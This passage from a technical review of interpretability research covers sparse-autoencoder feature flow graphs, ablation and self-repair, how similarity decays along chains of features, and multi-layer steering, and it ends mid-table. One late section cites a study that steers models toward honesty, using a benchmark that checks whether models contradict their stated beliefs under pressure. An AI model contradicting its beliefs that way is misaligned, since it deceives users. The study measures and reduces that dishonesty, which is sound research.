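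After the team removed an MLP predecessor, the later feature sometimes gained an active attention predecessor. The edit can't have caused this, because attention runs before the MLP. The team regards it as sporadic and uncommon. Rounding differences between two runs might explain it, because they can activate a feature that is almost exactly at its threshold.

The researchers suspect that removing a feature's sources in just one layer will rarely be enough to switch it off. By the time the feature appears, many earlier layers have shaped the activation around it. Removing it properly would mean making the activation look as if neither the feature nor the earlier features it came from had ever been there.

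### Compensation by other parts of the model

Language models can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described how removing one attention layer led another layer to compensate. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next token. If an earlier layer raises that score and its contribution is removed, the late layers lower the score less, which hides part of the effect of the removal.

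Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the head's direct contribution to the logit (score) of the correct next token with the amount by which that logit fell. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

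Removing heads in the later layers of several models led to repair in many cases, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so the correct token's score rose after the removal. Part of the repair, possibly about 30%, came from normalisation. The model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length before computing the scores, and removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so what remains has more effect on the scores. Setting the output of one head in Pythia-160M to zero reduced this factor on all the tokens where the head had mattered most. Some of the rest came from a few neurons that normally erase what earlier components write, and that erase less when less has been written.

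The erasing neurons suggest that compensation need not be a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are always working against the one that gets removed, and that the removal only makes their opposition visible. They gave four instruction-tuned models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model (the core) that carried more than half of the verdict. Then they changed the core's signal in steps. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is intact, at $\lambda=0$ it favours neither answer, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer. Between these limits, a later neuron's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

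$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A neuron with own = 1 and $\gamma=-3$ contributes −2 when the core is intact, +1 when the core is neutral and +4 when the signal is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule in all three states and was already opposing the core before the intervention, but someone who compared only the first two states would think that a backup had switched on. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope; 52 of these worked against the core and 16 worked with it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between.

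Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from a narrow true-or-false task and from components they selected for having output weights that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, well below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first comes from neurons in this task and the second from attention heads on general text.

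Other components can do little to compensate in the deactivation test, because the team reads the later feature at the end of the same layer. Only that layer's attention and MLP blocks can make up for a missing residual predecessor, only its MLP can make up for a missing attention predecessor, and nothing can make up for a missing MLP predecessor. Self-repair across later layers matters more for steering, where Laptev and colleagues invoke it. Plotting the later feature's raw value against $r$ could test for self-repair within a layer. For an MLP predecessor, the plot must be a straight line. For a residual predecessor, a straight line would mean a constant response from the blocks, and a kink would suggest a component that becomes active only after enough of the signal is removed.

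### Does a closer match have a larger effect?

The deactivation test mostly concerns best matches, and the team sorted the outcomes by matching rule and origin group rather than by similarity score. It therefore does not show how the effect changes as similarity falls. Balcells and colleagues had sampled the whole range in GPT-2 small, although they measured similarity with their activation statistics instead of decoder directions. For each statistic they split the scores into 10 equal ranges and drew 10 pairs per range from each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, which makes 1,100 pairs per statistic. They then did the following:

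1. Run a batch of text and record every feature's strength at the next layer, along with the SAE's reconstruction error at the current layer.
2. Run the same text again, encode the current stream with the SAE, and set the earlier feature to zero.
3. Rebuild the stream from the remaining features and add the recorded error back.
4. Pass the result on to the next layer, and take the absolute value of the mean change in the later feature.

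Adding the error back makes this edit the same as the one that Laptev and colleagues use at $r=0$. If the SAE rebuilds the stream $\mathbf{h}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, and the removed feature contributes $a\mathbf{v}$, then

$$(\hat{\mathbf{h}} - a\mathbf{v}) + (\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}) = \mathbf{h} - a\mathbf{v}$$

The main difference is that Balcells and colleagues edited the whole batch, so attention couldn't bring the feature back from other tokens.

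The average effect rose with all four statistics, but the relation was weak, and weakest for the Jaccard score. They concluded that their graph often points to causes but should be treated mainly as a record of correlations. Their measure may understate the relation. It is in units of activation, and the maximum strengths of GPT-2's features differ widely, so a small fractional loss in a strong feature can look bigger than the complete loss of a weak one. Dividing by the later feature's original strength, as Laptev's activation change does, would correct for this. Averaging before taking the absolute value also lets increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others. They also acknowledge that removing one of two redundant features appears to have no effect.

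The closest evidence on decoder similarity comes from Droste and colleagues' counts in Pythia. Removing the earlier feature strongly affected the later one about five times as often when their similarity was 0.7 or more as when it was below 0.5, so similarity partly predicts the effect.

A stricter requirement is that removing either of two matched features should have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, paired their features one to one by decoder direction, removed each feature in a pair separately, and compared the two changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

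| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, dictionary half as wide | 1,790 (70%) |

When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The test in Gemma lacks this sort of control. In another check, he kept every decoder direction but combined it with the encoder of a different feature. The decoder similarity of each pair was then exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

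He also derived how far two features differ at the layer where one removes them:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + q^2 - 2q\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' decoder directions, $\rho$ is how closely their strengths agree across tokens, and $q$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with $q=1$ and $c = \rho = 0.9$ have an error of 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is over the limit of 0.25. At $c=0.5$, the threshold for residual links in Laptev's steering graphs, the error is at least 1 when $q=1$, even if the features' strengths agree perfectly across tokens. Predictions from this formula were wrong for 23 to 34 pairs per setting, compared with 57 to 86 when he used only the encoder and decoder similarities.

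A pair can agree at the layer but still disagree in the output. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on new images. Conversely, Suvorikova and colleagues show that features with perpendicular decoder directions can change the output in the same way if the rest of the model maps both directions to the same result.

These experiments concern pairs at a single layer, and Li's are in vision models, so his pass rates don't carry over to edges between layers of Gemma. A predecessor also needn't be interchangeable with a later feature to cause it, as when the MLP turns one direction into another. But describing a lineage as one concept followed through several layers implies that its features are versions of each other. Cao and colleagues tested interchangeability more directly in language models by replacing a feature with its match from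 another layer and measuring the effect on the model's loss. Removing the earlier feature instead tests whether the later one depends on it.

### Features that detect a concept and features that write it

Removing a feature has no effect if the feature is never on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit by Bal (July 2026), looked for features that match a known concept almost perfectly but stay inactive when the concept is present. The main experiment uses a toy model that compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions. The model dropped 10 of the concepts and represented the other 22 well. Because Bal built the concepts, he knew each one's true direction, which nobody knows in a real language model.

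He trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the toy model's activations, a good one that keeps 4 features active at a time and a deliberately poor one that keeps 13. He matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction and counted a similarity of 0.90 or more as a recovery. Then he ran three checks:

- How often the matched feature fires when only its concept is present.
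- How much the concept's output drops when one removes the feature, relative to the average change in all the other outputs (ablation specificity).
- How much the concept's output rises when one switches the feature on, relative to the same average (steering specificity).

The second and third checks include side effects, which the deactivation test in Gemma did not measure for other features.

The headline result is that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar in the poor SAE never fire for their concept. The details of the audit don't support this figure. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17, with a similarity of 0.92, as being over the bar. When he retrained the SAEs under fixed, reproducible settings, the picture for the poor SAE changed considerably:

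| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered in the second run | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the feature never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Similarity of those matches | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986 to 0.9995 |

In the first round of experiments, the poor configuration had recovered only about 11% of the 22 concepts. Recovery rates differed so much between runs that no exact percentage is reliable. The finding that some nearly perfect matches never fire is more reliable, because such matches appeared in both SAEs and have a clear explanation.

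All five cases in the second run come from pairs of concepts that the toy model stores as opposite directions. For example, concepts 1 and 8 have a similarity of −0.9998. The good SAE learned one feature, number 78, for the line they share, and it points towards concept 1. Bal's matching ignores the sign, so feature 78 counted as the match for both concepts. It fired every time concept 1 was present and never for concept 8, since SAE activations can't be negative, so removing it had no effect on concept 8. But adding its direction with a minus sign raised concept 8's output 310 times as much as the average of the other outputs.

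So a direction that is useless for detecting a concept can still be excellent for writing it. Bal calls a feature read-inert if it never fires for its concept, and write-inert if switching it on doesn't change the concept's output. In all five cases, the feature was read-inert but not write-inert. A flow graph's similarity score compares only what two features write, so it can't identify read-inert features.

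The five cases would not appear in a flow graph, because the search by Laptev and colleagues takes the highest signed similarity and so ignores opposite directions. The other mechanism Bal describes could matter more. In the poor SAE, only a fixed number of features can be active at once, so a feature with nearly the right direction can still be displaced by others whenever its concept appears. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs don't fix that number, so this exact mechanism doesn't apply to them, but a related failure is possible in any dictionary, as when a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

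Cosine similarity was also more informative in the good SAE than in the poor one. Among matches that fired at least sometimes, its correlation with the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. If this holds beyond the toy model, similarity scores should be least reliable for Laptev's attention features, because the team doubts the quality of those SAEs.

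Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, at one layer. For each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping or cartography, he wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and took the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. With the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the 7 matched features never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

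One feature was the nearest match for eight of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cause is unclear. The estimated directions could be flawed, the dictionary could have too few distinct features, or the feature could really respond to many subjects. A flow graph can produce the same kind of hub, because its search can match many later features to one earlier feature. Removing a hub would affect many later features at once, whatever their subject. Counting how many later features share each predecessor would identify the hubs from the weights alone, before any removal experiment.

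## Does a lineage still hold after many layers?

The deactivation test in Gemma covers one step, from a predecessor to the feature at the end of the same layer. A flow graph of Gemma 2 2B has up to 25 such steps, and interpreting it relies on all of them. For example, Laptev and colleagues trace a Standard Model feature at layer 24 back to features about experiments in the early layers. Balagansky and colleagues chain their permutations from layer to layer and hypothesise that the result gets less accurate as the layers get further apart.

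### What a chain of similar directions guarantees

If feature A resembles B and B resembles C, A and C may still have little in common. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, worked out how little. The angle between A and C can't be larger than the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C. If the two links have similarities $c_1$ and $c_2$, the similarity of the ends is therefore at least

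$$c_1c_2-\sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}$$

If two consecutive links each have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first and last features have a similarity of at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A similarity of 0.9 is an angle of 25.8°, so the first and last features can be up to 77.5° apart after three links (a similarity of 0.22) and 103.4° apart after four, where the similarity is negative. After seven links, the last feature could point in the opposite direction to the first.

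The upper limit has a plus sign in place of the minus, so the product $c_1c_2$ lies in the middle of the possible range. The product is also what to expect if the direction drifts at random. Suppose each new feature keeps a share $c$ of the previous direction and adds something unrelated:

$$\mathbf{f}_{n+1} = c\,\mathbf{f}_n + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}_n$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_n$ is a random direction at right angles to $\mathbf{f}_n$. Its similarity to the first feature is zero on average, so each step multiplies the average similarity to that feature by $c$, giving $c^n$ after $n$ steps.

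| Similarity of each link | Guaranteed after 2 steps | After 3 | After 4 | Expected after 10 steps of random drift | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 | nothing | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Every link would need a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to guarantee a similarity of 0.5 between the first and last features after 25 steps. If each link is 0.9 and the direction drifts randomly, the expected similarity to the first feature falls to 0.09 after about 23 steps. That is roughly the highest similarity to expect among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B. With links of 0.5, the residual cut-off in Laptev's steering graphs, the features need not be similar at all after two steps, and random drift would lower the expected similarity to 0.06 after four.

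The particle-physics graph has two links well below 0.9, with scores of 0.30 into layer 7 and 0.48 into layer 17. Together they allow an angle of 134°, so the scores don't guarantee any similarity between the Dark Matter feature at layer 6 and the gauge boson feature at layer 17. Under random drift, the two weak links alone would leave a similarity of 0.14. If the nine links between those two all scored 0.9, the similarity would be 0.06.

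The same limit applies to correlation graphs, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two activation records after subtracting each record's average. The panic feature in GPT-2 small has correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 between successive layers from layer 0 to layer 5. The correlation between layers 0 and 5 could therefore be as low as 0.64, although the product of the five correlations is 0.92.

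### Three ways for a direction to change

These limits matter mainly to readers who have only the link scores. Anyone with the dictionaries can compute the similarity of any two features in a chain with one dot product, and a chain of 26 features has 325 pairs. At least three processes could give links of 0.9, and the way similarity falls with distance can help show which one did.

A similarity of 0.9 between features in adjacent layers could arise in at least three ways. First, the model's direction might never change, with each SAE learning it with its own unrelated error. Every feature then has the same similarity to the true direction (about 0.95), and any two features in the chain have a similarity of 0.9, however far apart they are. Second, the direction could drift randomly from layer to layer. Third, each layer could rotate the direction by 25.8° in the same plane.

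| Steps apart | Same direction, learned with errors | Random drift | Steady turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

Real chains would be less tidy because the search picks the closest feature at each step, which makes neighbours look somewhat more alike than pairs further apart, even when the lineage follows one persistent direction. Still, a nearly flat curve of similarity against layer distance would suggest such a direction. This check needs no text or interventions.

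A falling curve is harder to interpret, because it can come from a real lineage whose direction changes slowly or from a chain of separate features. Suppose the MLP in each layer reads the current direction and writes a correction that turns it by 10°. After nine layers the direction is at right angles to the original, but each version is computed from the one before, so removing the first would remove the last. A chain with the same scores can also arise if features for wars, pandemics and hospitals have all been in the stream since layer 2, each responding to its own words. If some dictionaries lack the right match, the search can step from one of these features to the next, although none of them influences the others.

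The first and last features in a lineage can be very similar even if the lineage broke in between. One layer could erase the direction that an earlier layer wrote, and a later MLP could write it again as part of a different computation.

Removing an ancestor affects a distant descendant in two ways. The direct effect is the drop in raw value from the one-step test, calculated the same way across any number of layers because the residual stream carries the ancestor's contribution forward. The indirect effect comes from the attention and MLP blocks in between, which would have responded to the ancestor. In the example of the turning direction, the direct effect is close to zero after nine layers, and the indirect effect accounts for nearly all of the change. Similarity scores contain no information about the indirect effect.

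### A test for a lineage

To find out whether a chain is a real lineage, one has to remove an ancestor several layers back and measure the descendant. The procedure could be:

1. Choose a few hundred features at a late layer, say 18, and follow each chain back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers.
2. Find texts on which both the ancestor and the descendant are active.
3. Remove the ancestor from the residual stream on every token, so that attention can't bring it back from earlier words.
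4. Record the share of the descendant's raw value that disappears, before the threshold applies.
5. Repeat the removal with the controls below.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| An ancestor of some other, randomly chosen feature | Whether the lineage has to be the right one |
| The closest match found directly across the gap | Whether the steps in between add anything |
| An unrelated feature of equal strength | How much any edit of that size does |
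| Other features at the descendant's layer | Whether the effect is specific to the descendant |

The one-step test in Gemma lacked the third control. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides a useful precedent by pairing each feature that responds to a single token with a random feature from the same SAE whose average strength is within a factor of two. Removing the single-token features had a significantly larger effect on the model's output scores than removing their matched features in 50 of 51 layer tests in Gemma 2 2B, but in only 27 of 51 in Gemma 3 1B. A control like this is therefore practical across whole models, but because the results differ between models, one would have to run it for each set of dictionaries. A factor of two is a fairly loose match, and a lineage test could instead match the strengths on the exact token.

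Li also scored replacements built from several features, because one SAE may split a feature that another SAE keeps whole. The same splitting can happen between layers, so it would make sense to remove a small group of close ancestors as well as the single ancestor in the chain. One could also remove the ancestor and then restore a feature from the middle of the chain to its original strength. If the ancestor's effect runs through the chain, the descendant should recover.

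Flow graphs would be best supported if the effect of removing an ancestor shrank slowly with distance and stayed well above all the controls. If removing the direct match had a larger effect than removing the ancestor in the chain, the chain would probably contain a wrong link. If every removal had a similar effect, the test would only be measuring how sensitive the descendant is to disturbance.

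A limited search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that has run such a test on a language model. The closest work, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removes whole groups of linked features. It links features in neighbouring layers when their activations correlate over the tokens of a prompt, drops features that are active too often, and treats each connected part of the remaining graph as a component. It then removes the components that correspond to the information in the prompt, amplifies unrelated ones, and examines how the model's predictions change. Because this removes features from several layers at once, it can't show whether the earliest ones act through the later ones. Two features at opposite ends of a component also needn't correlate, for the same reason that the ends of a flow graph needn't be similar.

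### How far one removal spreads in a model of cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measures effects between features over longer distances in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that takes a single cell as its input, with one token per gene. Kendiukhov removed each of 4,065 features at layer 5 in turn, on 20 cells from a human leukaemia cell line, and measured every SAE feature at layers 6, 11 and 17. He counted a pair of features as an edge if the later feature changed by more than 0.5 on Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) and had a consistency score above 0.7.

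He found 1,393,850 edges, an average of about 343 per removed feature. The median was 284, the maximum was 2,138, and eight features had no edges.

| Layer of the affected feature | Edges | Average per removed feature | Share of the 4,608 features at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 694,646 | 171 | 3.7% |
| 11 | 443,381 | 109 | 2.4% |
| 17 | 255,823 | 63 | 1.4% |

The average feature at layer 6 changed when any one of about 150 features at layer 5 was removed, whereas a flow graph would give it one residual parent. Twelve layers later, removing one feature still affected 63 features on average. If language models behave similarly, a drop in the descendant would be weak evidence of a lineage by itself, since many features would drop. The descendant would have to fall by more than most other features at its layer.

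The number of edges is uncertain. The experiment covers about 56 million pairs, of which 2.5% count as edges, so even a modest false positive rate could account for many of the edges. Kendiukhov reports no control run in which he removed a random direction of the same size. The SAEs also use TopK, which keeps only the 32 most active features, so a change in one feature can push another in or out of the top 32. This effect can create edges by itself.

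Geneformer also differs from a language model in that its tokens are genes rather than words. It was trained to fill in hidden genes, so each position can use information from all the others, whereas a position in a language model can't use later ones. The study is a single-author preprint, and its counts shouldn't be applied to Gemma, but they make it less plausible that one parent per feature is enough.

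A companion paper comes closer to a test of a lineage. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed 30 well-described features at each of four layers of Geneformer, on 200 cells. One result is a chain of three features, measured with SAEs trained on several tissues:

| Removed feature | Affected feature | Cohen's $d$ |
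|---|---|---|
| 0/2551, DNA damage response | 5/3538, DNA damage response | −3.84 |
| 5/3538, DNA damage response | 17/1269, transition to cell division | −2.66 |
| 0/2551, DNA damage response | 17/1269, transition to cell division | −2.30 |

In the third row, removing a feature weakens its expected descendant 17 layers later. Kendiukhov calls this a skip connection that bypasses the feature at layer 5, but the measurements don't establish that. Removing the first feature also weakens the one at layer 5, which could account for the whole effect on layer 17. Restoring the layer-5 feature after the removal would separate the two explanations. Kendiukhov also picked this chain as a striking example from thousands of edges, and gives no count of similar chains that failed. With cells from other tissues, the first link weakened from −3.84 to −1.30.

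In the same paper, Kendiukhov compared the causal edges with a co-activation graph, which links features that tend to fire together. Between 91% and 95% of the features affected by removing a feature five or six layers earlier were also in that graph, and he takes this as support for both methods. But the graph included 89% to 95% of all features at those layers, so features chosen at random would have overlapped about as much. The paper also gives conflicting edge totals, 52,116 in one place and 164,872 (summed over the four source layers) in another, so the individual effects are safer to use than the counts.

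The exhaustive study also removed related features in combination. Kendiukhov put together eight groups of three, drawing on layers 0, 5 and 11 and choosing features with the same or related biological functions, and measured the effect on layer 17. He divided the effect of removing all three by the sum of the three separate effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

The ratio would be 1 if the three features had separate effects that added up. It would be one third if they formed a perfect chain, because removing any one of them would do as much damage as removing all three. The average was 0.59 for features with the same function. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with several features carrying the same information, but a partial chain from layer 0 through layers 5 and 11 would give a similar number. The one group that combined two different functions had a ratio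 of 0.56, which is hard to explain with either account if features with a shared function are supposed to be special.

### Training features to have successors

All the methods so far link features from separately trained SAEs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) instead trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. Each layer keeps its own dictionary, unlike in a crosscoder.

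Let $\mathbf{h}^{(t)}$ be the residual stream as it enters layer $t$. An encoder turns it into a sparse list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}^{(t)}$, keeping the $K$ largest, and a decoder uses them to predict the stream one layer later, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)}$. Training has two phases:

1. In the first, with $K=64$, the prediction should match the real stream at the next layer. At the last layer it should lead to the same output probabilities as the original model.
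2. In the second, with $K=32$, training starts at the last layer and moves towards the first. For each earlier layer, the next layer's encoder, now frozen, converts both the predicted and the real stream into features, and the loss is the difference between the two lists:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}}^{(t+1)} - \mathbf{z}^{(t+1)} \right\rVert^2$$

Suppose the real stream at the next layer activates features 3 and 8 at strengths 2 and 1, while the predicted stream activates feature 3 at 2 and feature 5 at 1. The loss is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, even if features 5 and 8 have similar directions. Training order matters because each layer needs the finished dictionary above it as a target. Training from the first layer to the last gave worse steering results in all eight models.

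Those models are GPT-2 small, medium and large, three sizes of Pythia (160M, 410M and 1B), Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The team trained on a billion tokens of web text and averaged results over five random seeds. They compared the method with seven others, including ordinary SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders, cross-layer transcoders and end-to-end SAEs, which are designed to preserve the model's output.

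The encoder at layer $t$ takes only one token's vector as input, which doesn't include what attention is about to bring in from other tokens. The links therefore mostly describe what is carried forward at the same token position, and chains built from them could miss the same kind of information that the attention dictionaries in Gemma seem to miss.

### How concentrated are the links?

Kaneko and colleagues measure links with the decoder-to-encoder rule. The matrix $\mathbf{M}^{(t)} = \mathbf{W}_{enc}^{(t+1)}\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{(t)}$ contains the coupling from every feature at one layer to every feature at the next. For each earlier feature, they divide the absolute value of each coupling by the sum of the absolute values to get its share. If a feature has couplings 0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The top-5 ratio is the sum of the five largest shares. The effective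 rank estimates how many targets the coupling is spread over, which is about 3 in this example.

In GPT-2 Large, the new features had a top-5 ratio of 0.545 and an effective rank of 13, compared with 0.231 and 45 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.374 and 22 for crosscoders. They outperformed every other method in all eight models. Most of the improvement comes from the new objective, because a control that continued from the same first phase but kept predicting the dense stream reached a top-5 ratio of only 0.314.

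The researchers warn that these scores partly restate the training goal, and that they only confirm that the training had its intended effect. Their own controls illustrate the problem:

| Method, averaged over eight models | Top-5 ratio | Predictability of the next layer ($R^2$) | Change in output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the stream unchanged | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Learn a free map between feature lists | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
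| Sparse-to-sparse learning | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

$R^2$ is the share of variance in the next layer's feature scores, before all but the top $K$ are dropped, that a linear formula can predict from this layer's scores. KL divergence measures how much the output probabilities change when the sparse prediction replaces the real stream, so lower is better. The free map had the most concentrated links but predicted the next layer no better than copying the stream did. Concentrated links between weights can therefore coexist with poorly aligned activations, which is a reason for caution with any graph built from weights alone.

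Another worry is that the training creates lineages instead of finding them. A dictionary trained to give its features successors will show them even where the model's own computation has no such continuity. The new features describe the activations nearly as well as the control that predicted the dense stream, which is evidence against a strong version of this worry. In GPT-2 Large, they left 14.2% of the variance of the next layer's stream unexplained, against 13.7% for the control.

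### Four hops in GPT-2 Large

Kaneko and colleagues built chains in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, by following the strongest coupling from layer to layer. Their main example starts at feature 18342 of layer 14, which fires on phrases such as "excellent performance", and ends at feature 6118 of layer 17. The strongest successor holds 31%, 29% and 27% of the coupling at the three steps. In other chains, a feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it (22% and 18%), several attribution features merge, and a feature for local syntax gradually loses its successor as the coupling share falls from 17% to 7%.

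Averaged over 20 chains, the shares at the four hops were 28%, 26%, 25% and 24%, compared with 17%, 16%, 15% and 15% for end-to-end SAEs. Each share describes one hop and starts again from 100%, so the nearly level numbers don't show that the chains hold over many layers. For the main example, multiplying the three shares gives 2.4%, a rough estimate of how much of the first feature's coupling follows this path to the end. The estimate ignores other paths to the same target and the signs of the couplings.

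The team also checked whether linked features mean the same thing. One language model described 50 features from layer 17 and their strongest targets, and another, which wasn't told the method, judged whether each pair expressed the same concept. It judged that 72% of the new pairs matched, compared with 48% of those from end-to-end SAEs and 2% of random pairs. This test again covers only a single hop. Using the same judge to compare the two ends of each chain would take almost no extra work and would show whether the concept stays the same from one end to the other.

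### Removal and steering

To test removal, Kaneko and colleagues zeroed the one, two, four or eight strongest active features at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original model's. Averaged over the eight models, the effect was 0.216 for their method and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, although end-to-end SAEs did better on Pythia-160M. Kaneko and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the flow-graph experiments need, removing other active features matched for activation strength. In GPT-2 Large, removing the strongest features had 1.52 times the effect of removing the matched ones, and the two removals changed a similar share of the hidden state (14.3% and 14.6%). The ratio for end-to-end SAEs was 1.37.

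This shows that the strongest features matter for the output. It doesn't show that feature 18342 at layer 14 causes feature 6118 at layer 17, because the team measured the output and not the later feature. They acknowledge having no complete causal traces of a feature across all layers. To test that link, they would only need to record the later features during the removals, since they already have the chains, the dictionaries and a strength-matched control.

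For steering, they computed how much more active each feature is in positive than in negative film-review sentences, or in correct than in incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied this difference by a factor $\alpha$ and added it to the feature activations at every layer. Because the same $\alpha$ can change the output by different amounts with different methods, they tuned it for each method until the output probabilities had moved by 0.05 nats per token. Sentiment shift is the average change in the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment. Truthfulness gain is the improvement in multiple-choice accuracy.

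| Model | Sentiment shift, new method | Best other method | Truthfulness gain, new method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.197 | 0.178 | 0.498 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.550 | 0.471 |

The new method had the largest gain in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than all the others in 12. The ranking stayed the same at output shifts of 0.01 and 0.10. Matching the output shift is an improvement on comparisons in which one method changes the output more than another.

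The truthfulness gains are hard to interpret because their unit is unclear. If 0.498 is a fraction, steering raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) by almost 50 percentage points, which would be extraordinary. If it is in percentage points, the gain is less than one question in a test set of 163. The ranking of the methods is therefore easier to use than the sizes of the gains.

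These gains are also measured against a degraded version of the model, not the original. Steering replaces every layer's output with the sparse prediction, and this replacement alone raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 6.8% and lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 2.2 points. Ordinary transcoders raised perplexity by 11.8% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

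The steering doesn't use the chains. It adds a difference vector over all the features at each layer, with no special role for the strongest successors. The gains are evidence that the features are useful for controlling the output, but they would be the same without tracing any lineages.

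## Does steering along a flow graph beat steering one feature?

Kaneko and colleagues steered with features at every layer but did not use the links between them. Laptev and colleagues used the links to choose which features to steer in Gemma 2 2B. They believe they were the first to control a model's text with SAE features from several layers. In a suppression test, steering with their graphs worked better than steering with only the features the graphs started from. In the promotion tests, steering more of the graph usually made the topic stronger but often made the text worse. None of the tests shows whether the links helped or whether the effect came only from a larger total change to the model's activations.

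### One large push or several small ones

Weakening a concept through a single feature may require a large change, which Laptev and colleagues argue can move the activations far from the values the rest of the model normally works with. A flow graph shows which other features contribute to that feature, so one could change each of them a little instead.

Some simple geometry shows where the benefit could come from. Suppose the residual stream has length 100, and a push of length 40 at right angles to it turns it by 22°. Four pushes of length 10 at successive layers turn it by only about 6° at the first layer. But the stream carries each push forward, so they add up. If any two of the four directions have cosine similarity $c$, the combined push has length $10\sqrt{4+12c}$:

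| Similarity between the four directions | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 40 |

A flow graph selects features with similar directions, so by the last of the four layers the residual stream has moved nearly as far as it would under the single push. Any benefit has to come from the layers in between, where the attention and MLP blocks receive a mildly altered input and may write related content themselves, as they would if the text had mentioned the concept. In suppression, removing a concept early could stop later blocks from building on it, which would leave less to remove.

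Some of the evidence for spreading the push comes from methods that don't use SAE features. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, computed one honesty direction per layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. They added all of these directions, with a strength that peaks at the middle layer and fades on either side. Their benchmark first asks a model what it believes, then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure. Spreading beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models, according to their results (their conclusion gives five of seven for the single-layer comparison). The honesty scores for three of the models show how much the outcome can vary:

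| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
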